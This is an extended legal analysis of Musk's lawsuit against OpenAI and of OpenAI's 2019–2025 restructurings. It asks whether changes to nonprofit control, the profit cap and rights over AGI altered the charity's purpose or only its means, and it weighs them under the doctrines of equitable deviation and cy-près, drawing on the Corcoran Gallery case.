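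The order left uncertain whether a charitable trust existed at all. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took it to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). A footnote in the order accepts Musk's standing as a donor at that stage. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, a widely shared commentary, therefore goes too far when it places the uncertainty in his standing and concludes that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly been entitled to sue. An attorney general who relied on Musk's gifts would also have had to prove that a trust existed.

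**The ruling of January 2026.** In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk could not sue and that there was no trust to enforce. It argued in part that he had given most of the money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity, which takes legal ownership of the money and lets the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI said Musk had taken his tax deduction and given up his rights.

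The judge disagreed. In the text on FindLaw, she reasons that Musk kept the right to advise the funds, that the funds did send the money to OpenAI, and that the opposite rule would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

OpenAI's better argument was that Musk had made an ordinary unrestricted gift. The Restatement (Third) provides that an outright gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, and Katz relies on the same passage. Musk replied that he had attached terms requiring OpenAI to be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found a real dispute about whether he had, which was enough for a trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor's condition must add something to the charity's existing mission. Her example was a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust even though the hospital already does medical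 research.

This reasoning could considerably narrow the range of unrestricted gifts, because many people who give to a charity with one main purpose mention that purpose when they give. Brody describes a more cautious federal appeals decision from 1961, which applied North Carolina law and held that publicity for the March of Dimes campaign against polio did not restrict the gifts donors made in response. If a charity's public appeal does not bind it, friendly emails about its ideals may not either.

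The case also produced evidence that embarrassed OpenAI but did little to prove a trust. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote privately that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". This is relevant to Brockman's honesty, but a trust depends on the intent the donor showed when he gave, and OpenAI pointed out that Musk had made most of his gifts before the reassurances of late 2017.

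The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit dismantled. In her closing statement, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026).

The nine jurors never decided whether she was right, because on 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they answered only the first question on the verdict form, and that answer disposed of both the breach of trust claim and a claim for unjust enrichment. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not need to consider whether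 Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

The breach of trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had strong evidence that he did. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk responded that the change had been gradual, and that nobody had told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its intellectual property. He said he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

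The verdict was advisory, so the judge had the final say. Associated Press (2026) reported that she adopted it as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). On appeal, he would first have to overturn the finding on the time limit, and he would then still need to prove that a trust existed.

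Neither the jury nor the judge determined whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, so nobody had to classify the two terms he claimed, open source and nonprofit status. If they were binding, a court would have had to decide whether each was part of the purpose or only a means of achieving it, and then whether deviation or cy-près applied. The 2015 certificate mentions open source in its statement of purpose, which would have helped Musk on that term. On nonprofit status, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still exists.

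A finding that Musk waited too long depends on what he personally knew. It does not make the 2019 restructuring lawful or stop an attorney general from arguing that OpenAI's certificate binds its assets to the purposes for which it received them.

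## Which terms of the restructurings were means and which were purpose

Between 2019 and 2025 OpenAI changed who did its research, who controlled the business, whether the mission outranked profit, how much investors could earn, and who would decide what happens to AGI. One term of a restructuring can change the means while another changes the purpose, so a court would compare each term with the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has had two versions of that purpose.

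### The purpose clauses of 2015 and 2020

OpenAI, Inc. filed its first certificate on 8 December 2015. Not For Private Gain dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020, 13 months after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company.

| | Certificate of 2015 | Certificate as amended in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research |
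| Other work | None listed | The nonprofit "may" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology and its benefits, including policy and safety research |
| What happens to the technology | OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
| Private gain | Not organized for anyone's private gain | The same |

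A court would judge the 2019 restructuring by the purpose of 2015, and the 2024 and 2025 plans mainly by the purpose of 2020.

The 2020 main clause covers only AGI, whereas the 2015 clause covered any kind of AI, but it allows much more. The 2015 clause named only one activity, providing money, while the 2020 clause lets the nonprofit do almost anything that helps to ensure a good result.

This creates a problem for OpenAI's critics, who rely on different texts. Chan Loui and Not For Private Gain rely on the amended purpose, whose word "ensure" is the best textual support for the nonprofit's control of the company. The April 2025 petitioners argue that the 2015 purpose still binds OpenAI's early assets. If they are right, their position on open source is stronger but the argument for control is weaker, because a charity that funds AI research has no particular need to control an AI company.

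**Was open source part of the purpose?** Open-sourcing a program means publishing it so that anyone can inspect, change and run it. OpenAI's commitment to do this is in Article THIRD of its original certificate, and another article irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to "the purposes in Article THREE". The petitioners can therefore argue that everything in Article THIRD, including the open-source commitment, is part of the purpose. OpenAI also told California's attorney general in its 2017 registration that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities". A court that followed *Queen of Angels* would consider such descriptions.

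OpenAI can reply that Article THIRD uses "specific purpose" only for funding AI technology. The sentence on open source comes afterwards and concerns what OpenAI will do with the results. The 2015 purpose already included distribution, and open source is one way to distribute software.

A medical charity might promise to seek to publish its drug formulas, and later decide to give patients the drugs but keep the formulas secret. Patients would still get their medicine, but other manufacturers could no longer make it, and everyone would depend on the charity's willingness to keep supplying it. If the charity's purpose is only to treat patients, publishing the formulas was a means, but if its purpose is also to prevent anyone from monopolizing the drugs, the charity has given up part of that purpose.

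The commitment to open-source technology was probably a means. The 2015 certificate does not mention preventing a monopoly, and the words "seek to" and "when applicable" suggest that open-sourcing was a method OpenAI could choose not to use. But the commitment that replaced it, to distribute the technology, is much weaker than it looks, because selling access to a chatbot also counts as distribution.

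### The missing word "safely"

In early 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its annual tax form for 2024. The forms for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form gives it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He expects it to be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission statement mentions it.

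OpenAI probably did not change its legal purpose by dropping "safely" from its tax form, because a charity doesn't amend its certificate by filing a tax form. The form's new wording matches the main clause of the certificate, which has never contained "safely". The word appears further down, in the passage on work that the nonprofit may support, where it still offers weak protection.

OpenAI had reworded the line before. Simon Willison compared the forms on his weblog and found that OpenAI dropped "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" in 2020 and replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in 2021. The certificate had referred to AGI since April 2020, but the form's 2020 wording, which Fortune (2026) reproduces, still described a goal of advancing digital intelligence, so OpenAI evidently did not keep the two texts consistent.

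OpenAI's old mission statements could still serve as evidence of how it understood its purpose, and they would help both sides. From 2021 to 2023 OpenAI told the tax authorities that its mission was to "build" general-purpose AI, which counts against critics' argument that building AGI was never the mission. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" would help the critics. OpenAI could still defend that phrase after 2019, because the capped-profit company had no obligation to make a profit, but it would be much harder to defend for a PBC, whose directors have to weigh their stockholders' financial interests.

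### The for-profit subsidiary

One way to classify a term is to ask whether, without it, the nonprofit could still do what its purpose clause describes. If it could, the term was probably a means. But deviation allows a change only when the change serves the purpose, so a court could classify a term as a means and still refuse to let OpenAI drop it.

Keeping the research inside the nonprofit passes this test easily. The 2015 certificate describes a charity that provides funding, and the original bylaws have an article on administering grants. OpenAI's founders also expected to reward their staff well. In a May 2015 email to Musk that Not For Private Gain quotes, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit and that the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

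The *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) reports that when Altman was asked at OpenAI's launch why it wouldn't try to make a profit, he answered that the "misaligned incentives" would be "suboptimal to the world as a whole". This is the best evidence that developing AI without a profit motive was itself the purpose, but Altman was explaining why a nonprofit would serve the world better, which is a reason for choosing a means. The certificate's rule against private gain applies to the nonprofit, which still has no owners. Creating a subsidiary is the clearest change of means in OpenAI's history, as long as the nonprofit controlled it.

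### Nonprofit control

Neither certificate mentions control. Both sides can find support in the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI describes the Charter as the principles it uses "to execute on" its mission and as reflecting its "strategy", which suggests that the Charter is mostly about means. OpenAI also writes there that it will consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", and a nonprofit could help another laboratory without controlling any company.

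But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers quoted the first phrase to California's attorney general. If advocacy is not enough, it is hard to see how a foundation that made grants and had no say over any AI company could do the same job.

Control is best described as a means that the nonprofit could not give up without a substitute. In principle the nonprofit could influence AGI in some other way, but the December 2024 plan did not provide one. Under that plan, it would have kept its money but lost its only strong influence over how anyone develops AGI, so it would have had to pursue a different purpose.

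The October 2025 deal is different because the nonprofit kept enough power to keep pursuing its purpose. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors and must approve in writing any change to the PBC's stated mission, any sale of material assets, and most new stock that carries a vote on directors. It no longer manages the business, so its control is weaker, but this is still a change of means.

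### The mission's priority over profit

OpenAI has not published the full operating agreement of the capped-profit company, but the clause that put the mission first is public. Under this clause, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The clause also appears on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was an affiliate through which OpenAI's employees appear to have held their profit interests.

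The clause had no exceptions and covered prices, partnerships and product design as much as safety. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI's board could still consider the interests of investors and employees whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing would have to consider them constantly.

The October 2025 deal replaced this single rule with two.

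| | Capped-profit company | PBC on safety and security | PBC on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission | Comes first | The only interest that directors may consider | One of three interests that directors balance |
| Stockholders' or investors' profit | Counts if it helps the mission | Does not count | Counts for its own sake |

On questions of safety and security, the new rule is stricter than the old one. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule is in the same article of the PBC's certificate as the mission, so the nonprofit must approve any change to it.

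Suppose that delaying a new model by three months for more testing would cost OpenAI $3 billion. The directors cannot count that as a loss to stockholders. But if they believe that humanity is safer when OpenAI stays ahead of its competitors, and that the company needs the $3 billion to do so, they could count the same loss as harm to the mission. The old rule also had this weakness, which is probably unavoidable in a charity that pursues its mission by running an expensive business.

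On everything else, a PBC's directors weigh the mission against stockholders' interests. Suppose that free access for schools in poor countries would cost $2 billion a year and earn nothing. Under the old rule, the directors would have asked whether this was a good use of $2 billion for the mission. A PBC's directors can refuse because stockholders would be better off without the expense. They can also agree, and a court would almost certainly uphold either decision because Delaware's standard for judging the balance is loose.

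AGI could fail to benefit all of humanity by causing harm, or by enriching a small group while most people gained little. The new safety and security rule mainly addresses the first danger. Decisions about who gets the benefits, and at what price, generally fall under ordinary balancing, although "benefits all of humanity" seems to cover them as much as it covers safety.

Much now depends on whether a decision is classed as a safety issue. Suppose OpenAI could design a chatbot to keep lonely people talking for hours. The extra revenue would count in full if this were an ordinary product decision, but not at all if it were a safety issue. The memorandum with California applies the rule to all decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, but it doesn't define safety and security. Delaware describes the rule as covering safety and security issues related to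 "the OpenAI enterprise and its technology" (Delaware News, 2025), which is broad but no more exact. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interprets the phrase. The group asked, for instance, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

OpenAI has a good argument that giving the mission priority over profit was a means rather than part of the purpose. The rule was a term in a subsidiary's contracts, and OpenAI wrote it more than three years after founding the charity. The nonprofit has kept its own purpose, and its directors must still act to further it. Charities also own shares in companies that have no duty to any charitable mission. OpenAI correctly adds that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its stated mission, but a duty to balance the mission against profit is much weaker than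 a duty to put it first.

Critics can answer that the principle is older than the contracts. The 2015 certificate requires the nonprofit to operate "exclusively" for its stated purposes. While the nonprofit did the research itself, it had no investors whose interests it could weigh. When the research moved into a company with investors, the priority clause preserved most of what the word "exclusively" had guaranteed. Without the clause, the company does the same work partly for the stockholders' benefit.

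Suppose the trustees of the Mill Street clinic move it into a company whose directors must balance treating uninsured patients against paying dividends. The wording of the trust's purpose is unchanged, and the trustees still choose the company's directors. But the company might now close the Saturday clinic to pay a larger dividend, and the trustees could never have closed it for that reason.

The question is close, but the mission's priority over profit was probably a means. Courts would examine the nonprofit's purpose, which has not changed, and the nonprofit must use its powers over the company for that purpose. One of those powers is to sue directors who neglect their duty to balance profit with the public benefit. This requires 2% of the shares, and the nonprofit has 26%. It might be the first stockholder to win such a suit, since Not For Private Gain identified no reported case by May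 2025 in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. To win, the nonprofit would have to prove more than that the directors had put profit first in a particular decision.

Even if the mission's priority over profit was a means, OpenAI would find it difficult to justify giving it up under equitable deviation. That priority applied the charity's purpose to every decision the company made, so OpenAI would have to show that balancing the mission against profit serves the mission better than putting the mission first.

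### The profit cap

OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's stakes in the capped-profit company, including its claim to everything above the caps, as its principal charitable assets. That is probably the right view of the cap. A claim to future profits is property, and a charity can usually exchange one investment for another at full value without changing its purpose.

The argument that the cap was part of the purpose depends on the scale of the profits. Altman said in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, it might capture all of the world's future wealth, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". If he was right, the cap would help to decide who benefits from AGI, which is the subject of the purpose clause. But OpenAI negotiated the cap with investors and expected it to be lower in later rounds, and a purpose doesn't normally change between funding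 rounds. The shares that replaced the charity's claim to profits above the cap also belong to the charity, which must use the proceeds for its purpose.

If the cap was a means, the main question is whether the nonprofit received enough in exchange for giving it up. Suppose investors put in $1 billion, with their returns capped at 100 times that amount, and only they and the nonprofit have a claim. The investors receive the first $100 billion and the nonprofit receives everything after that. If the company produces V billion dollars, the nonprofit receives V − 100 billion dollars under the cap, or nothing if V is below 100. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26V billion dollars. The two amounts are equal when V − 100 = 0.26V, or at about $135 billion.

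| Total value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $520 billion |

Below $135 billion, the nonprofit does better with the shares, and above that it does worse. The crossing point is about 1.35 times the total cap, whatever the cap is.

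The comparison depends heavily on small chances of enormous success. Suppose the company will produce either $100 billion or $2 trillion. The old claim pays nothing in the first case and $1.9 trillion in the second, so it is worth more on average than the shares if the chance of the second outcome exceeds about 2%. If the total cap and the lower outcome are both $250 billion instead, the chance must exceed about 5%. The exchange will therefore seem very costly for the nonprofit to somebody who thinks AGI is likely to transform the economy, but a bargain to somebody who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary large company.

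Like the earlier calculation with a $250 billion cap, this example leaves out how long the old claim might have taken to pay, the nonprofit's own capped stake (about 2%, according to reports in 2023) and its warrant, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. It also assumes that the company issues no more shares, though new shares would shrink the nonprofit's 26%. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the value of the nonprofit's equity at close to $200 billion.

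The separate caps of later investors make the biggest difference. The cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment was $60 billion, only six times the $10 billion it put in, but the cap was due to rise by 20% a year. After ten increases it would be about $370 billion, and the crossing point for that investment alone would be about $500 billion. A cap that grows this quickly is much weaker than the one OpenAI announced in 2019, so the nonprofit gave up less in 2025 than the $1 billion example suggests.

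The *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* also describes Microsoft's right to as much as 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. The petitioners concluded that the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future. They were criticizing the capped-profit company, but their conclusion is also a reason to prefer 26% of the shares. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its most recent caps, as Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025, so nobody outside the company and its advisers can do this calculation properly.

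### Rights over AGI

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have decided what to do with AGI once OpenAI had built it. Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter gives the examples of subsidizing access to AGI and transferring control of it to a government body. A company with stockholders would be unlikely to do either if it would lose a great deal of money.

In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up that right and received a right of access. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC must provide, without charge, the research, models, intellectual property and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* compared an earlier version of this arrangement, as described by OpenAI's lawyers, to the license that a commercial partner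 gets. The final terms are better for the nonprofit than such a license, because a commercial partner has to pay and doesn't have the last word on what it needs. But the right covers only the nonprofit's own use of the technology, and the nonprofit cannot decide on its own who else may use it.

OpenAI can argue that the right to govern AGI was a means. The right is not in either certificate, and the nonprofit still appoints the directors who will make decisions about AGI. It might also be hard to say exactly when a system counts as AGI, so a right that depended on the answer could have caused years of litigation.

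These are reasonable points, but of all the terms OpenAI changed, this one was the closest to its purpose. Since 2020 that purpose has been about AGI and who benefits from it, and the nonprofit's right applied to exactly that decision. The PBC's directors will now make the decision, and unless it is a safety or security issue, they will have to weigh humanity's interest against their stockholders'. The nonprofit also gave up the right before it could ever use it, though perhaps not long before it could have. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach what he considers AGI, at least inside the company, before 2027.

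Classifying the terms one at a time tends to favor OpenAI, because a charity can usually manage without any one means. The Mill Street trustees could replace the building, the doctors or the opening hours and still treat the uninsured, but they could not do so if they gave up all three at once and kept only the trust deed. The December 2024 plan came close to this, since the nonprofit would have lost control, priority, the cap and its rights over AGI together. In October 2025 it lost the cap and its rights over AGI, but it kept part of its control, and the mission still comes first on safety and security. A court could reasonably find that the first plan changed OpenAI's purpose and the second changed only its means, even though many of the same terms changed in both.

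## Whether the need for capital meets either legal test

OpenAI has justified each restructuring by saying that it needed more money than its existing structure could raise. Equitable deviation would require it to show that it had not foreseen the cost and that the old terms obstructed its purpose. Cy-près would require it to show that the purpose itself had become impracticable.

### OpenAI's evidence

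OpenAI's lawyers made the argument most fully in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. According to OpenAI, its 2020 language model GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. That is equivalent to doubling every seven or eight weeks. The comparison probably exaggerates how fast OpenAI's total needs grew, because GPT-1 was a small research model, but donations could hardly have kept up with even much slower growth. The lawyers also put the cost of developing GPT-3 in the "billions of dollars", which is hard to believe because the donations and investments OpenAI has described up to then total only a little over $1.2 billion.

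By 2025 OpenAI's competitors were spending far more. The lawyers cite Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, Google's plan to spend $75 billion, and the more than $12 billion that Musk had raised for his company xAI. They write that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer conventional shares, and that those who did invest insisted on changes to its structure. They don't name these investors or estimate how much investment OpenAI lost.

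The terms of two deals support the claim that OpenAI had to restructure to raise capital. Ebrahim describes how, in late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business without profit caps. On 31 March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second of up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI's for-profit "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning the rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much. Under these terms, OpenAI would never have received the other $20 billion without restructuring, although Chan Loui describes it as money that OpenAI might have had to return.

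### Whether the cost was unforeseen

To assess the 2019 restructuring, a court would look at what the founders expected in 2015. The lawyers say the founders knew they would need "significant funding" but thought donors would provide it. A few years later OpenAI was talking about $10 billion, more than 70 times the $137 million donors had given in cash. A court would probably accept that nobody had foreseen this.

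The profit cap is a harder case because OpenAI created it in 2019, when it already knew that its costs were rising very fast. A year earlier, its Charter had said that it expected to need "substantial resources". When OpenAI announced the plan of December 2024, it wrote that "we once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined", and "once again" weakens any claim that the need was a surprise. But the amounts had grown enormously. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was putting the cost of creating AGI at trillions of dollars. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had expected to need more money but had no idea how much more.

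In most deviation cases, trustees ask a court to release them from terms that a donor set, often long ago. OpenAI would be asking for release from terms it wrote itself in 2019. A court could check old forecasts to find out what OpenAI expected, and might be less sympathetic to OpenAI than to trustees who had inherited a donor's mistake.

### Whether the old terms obstructed the purpose

**Relying on donations.** OpenAI could not have built leading AI systems on $137 million in donations, so its case for the 2019 restructuring is strong if its purpose required building them. But its purpose in 2015 was to fund AI research, and $137 million pays for a lot of research. Even so, under the Restatement (Third), OpenAI would need to show only that circumstances hindered its purpose, and a charity whose budget is far too small to matter in its field could probably show that.

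There is much less evidence that the nonprofit's control was an obstacle. The lawyers attribute the trouble with investors to the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and SoftBank's published condition is about how the company shares out its profits. Neither mentions who appoints the directors. Fortune reported that the SoftBank deal had originally required a fully for-profit corporation, but also that Altman still expected the deal to go ahead after OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control.

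Altman's remarks that day are the best evidence against the claim that nonprofit control had to end. He conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but called the new plan "well over the bar of what we need" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Altman was promoting the plan and had reason to sound confident. Even so, OpenAI would find it difficult to argue in court that control had substantially impaired its purpose after its chief executive had said this.

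OpenAI's evidence is better on the profit cap, because the 2024 and 2025 deals both put money at risk if the old financial terms stayed in place. But OpenAI had agreed to those conditions. If the trustees of the Mill Street clinic accepted a loan that they had to repay at once unless they left Mill Street, the threat to the clinic would be real, but it would mostly be evidence of what the lender wanted and what the trustees were willing to sign.

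The cap was also supposed to affect how OpenAI raised and made money. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company limited returns so that "we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A safeguard like this will put off some investors even when it works well. To justify removing it, OpenAI would have to show that the lost investment did more harm to the mission than the cap prevented. Altman accepted a similar trade-off in May 2025, when he said of investors who didn't care about the mission that he was "happy not to have their money".

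### Whether the purpose requires OpenAI to build AGI

The disagreement over cy-près is more basic, because it concerns what OpenAI's purpose is. OpenAI's lawyers in one passage describe its mission as "to build AGI that benefits all of humanity". If that is the purpose, a laboratory that can't afford enough computers can't carry it out. But the certificate uses "ensure" where the lawyers use "build", and Chan Loui argues that the purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, not for OpenAI to develop it first. On her reading, a shortage of capital would slow OpenAI down without making its purpose impracticable. She also reports that experts worried about AI's existential risks think OpenAI could pursue AGI more slowly and thoughtfully, and that the nonprofit structure was meant for exactly this.

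The best evidence for Chan Loui's reading is the Charter's assistance clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a like-minded project that comes close to AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI published it in 2018, before adopting its current purpose clause. If OpenAI's purpose had been to build AGI itself, keeping the promise would have meant abandoning that purpose. So being overtaken cannot, on its own, count as failure.

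OpenAI can reply, with good reason, that the promise covers only competitors with the right values. If Meta or xAI were about to build AGI, OpenAI would owe them no help, and if OpenAI dropped out, there might be nobody at the frontier with a duty to the public. The lawyers make roughly this argument when they warn that AGI could end up with companies that have no charitable mission. But their examples of competitors are xAI, Meta and Google. They don't discuss Anthropic, a PBC that presents itself as focused on safety, and OpenAI would have to explain why it could not fulfill its mission by helping such a company.

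Helping a competitor also requires having something to offer, which fits the Charter's commitment to stay on the "cutting edge". A laboratory several years behind would have little to contribute and little influence. The most sensible reading is probably that OpenAI has to be close enough to the frontier to affect what happens there, but doesn't have to be first.

On that reading, the amount of money matters. A court would want to know how far OpenAI would have fallen behind with half the SoftBank investment. The lawyers write that its ability to ensure beneficial AGI "will be compromised" if it cannot compete with better-funded businesses, which is a much weaker claim than impracticability. They also don't identify a level of funding that would be enough. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that the company has more than $665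 billion in commitments for chips and data centers. If having less money than a competitor justified cy-près, OpenAI could invoke it again whenever Google raised its budget.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that drop the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). This may weaken the promise as a commitment for the future, but the promise is still evidence of what OpenAI meant by its purpose in 2020.

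### The Corcoran Gallery: cy-près granted for lack of money

Courts sometimes accept that a charity has run out of money. In 1869 the banker William Wilson Corcoran created a perpetual trust for a public art gallery in Washington. Congress incorporated its trustees as a nonprofit the next year, and they later added an art college. By 2014 the trustees wanted to give the college and its building to George Washington University and more than 17,000 works of art to the National Gallery of Art. This would break the terms of the trust, so they petitioned the Superior Court of the District of Columbia for cy-près.

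Judge Robert Okun found it possible but impracticable for the Corcoran to continue. He required the trustees to show more than inconvenience or difficulty. According to *No More Strings Attached* (Brankov, 2015), they had to prove that carrying on under the existing terms would be "unreasonably difficult" and "not viable or feasible".

The Corcoran had lost money in eleven of the previous thirteen years. O'Donnell (2014), in *Corcoran Merger Approved, Cy Prés Ruling Treats Deaccession as Non-Starter*, compares the Corcoran's budget of $28 million with its income of $18 million from tuition, up to $1.7 million from admissions and events, and $3.8 million from donors. That left a gap of nearly $5 million a year, before subtracting about $5 million in financial aid from the tuition. The Corcoran also couldn't afford to renovate its building, which needed at least $71 million of work, including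 more than $12 million immediately.

Nine students, teachers and staff members opposed the petition. They and the trustees called a total of eleven witnesses over a six-day hearing. The opponents argued that the trustees had exaggerated the crisis and could raise more money, but Okun found their hopes unrealistic. He also considered a partnership with the University of Maryland, which offered less money and carried more risk, and the sale of some of the art, which could have led the museum to lose its accreditation and loans from other museums. He did not simply defer to the trustees or to the District's attorney general. He found that the trustees had proved their case on the balance of the evidence, which was all they had to do.

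A critic in ArtsJournal (2014) complained that Okun had too readily believed the Corcoran's failed leaders when they testified that they could not find adequate funding. But Okun had at least heard witnesses on both sides, whereas no court has made findings on OpenAI's claims about its investors.

OpenAI's financial problem was also very different. The Corcoran couldn't cover its ordinary costs or repair its building, whereas OpenAI's lawyers feared that it would fall behind richer companies. In March 2025 OpenAI signed a deal that valued it at $260 billion before the new money, and SoftBank was committed to investing $20 billion even if OpenAI never restructured. Okun's standard concerned whether the Corcoran could carry on, and he did not consider whether it could compete with the National Gallery.

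One part of the ruling would help OpenAI. Opponents blamed the Corcoran's trustees for its troubles, but Okun held that past mismanagement was irrelevant unless the trustees had meant to damage the institution. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's decision to accept SoftBank's conditions would not rule out cy-près, though it might still make a judge doubt that the conditions were necessary.

The trustees also had to propose a use as near as possible to Corcoran's intention. They found two institutions that would keep teaching art and showing it to the public in Washington. If OpenAI had been unable to continue, the closest equivalent would have been to transfer its staff and technology to another safety-conscious AI project, much as the assistance clause describes. The December 2024 plan, with its grants for health, education and science, was much further from the original purpose.

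### Raising money with the nonprofit still in control

Since October 2025 OpenAI has shown that it can raise large sums without removing the nonprofit. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalization. RTTNews' *SoftBank Completes $22.5 Bln Second Closing Investment In OpenAI* reports that other investors contributed $11 billion and had wanted to invest more. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank supplied $30 billion of this, and its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its expected total investment at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company.

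The large rounds before and after the recapitalization came with different conditions.

| Round | Did the nonprofit have control? | Did OpenAI cap returns? | Amount | Reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Yes | Yes | $6.6 billion | Turns into debt unless OpenAI becomes a more traditional business without caps |
| Agreed in March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion depends on changing how the company shares out profits |
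| March 2026 | Yes | No | $122 billion | $35 billion from Amazon depends on a public offering or a technological milestone |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports the Amazon condition, which is another sign that investors wanted shares they could eventually sell. They can have such shares while the nonprofit appoints the board. OpenAI was still "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (Fortune, 2026) when it filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026.

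Fundraising has become harder since then. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has lowered these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, and it now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By 6 November it had reportedly received $11 billion. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026) attributes the difficulty to falling valuations across the AI industry, competition from Anthropic for the same investors, and pressure on revenue. A company without a nonprofit parent would face these problems too.

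All this seriously weakens the claim that OpenAI had to end the nonprofit's control. If investors provided $122 billion and OpenAI prepared to go public despite that control, it's hard to argue that the control obstructed the purpose, let alone made it impracticable. OpenAI's directors may have honestly believed otherwise in December 2024, when they couldn't know how investors would respond. But that belief would not have been enough for Okun, who required more than trustees' good faith to approve a petition.

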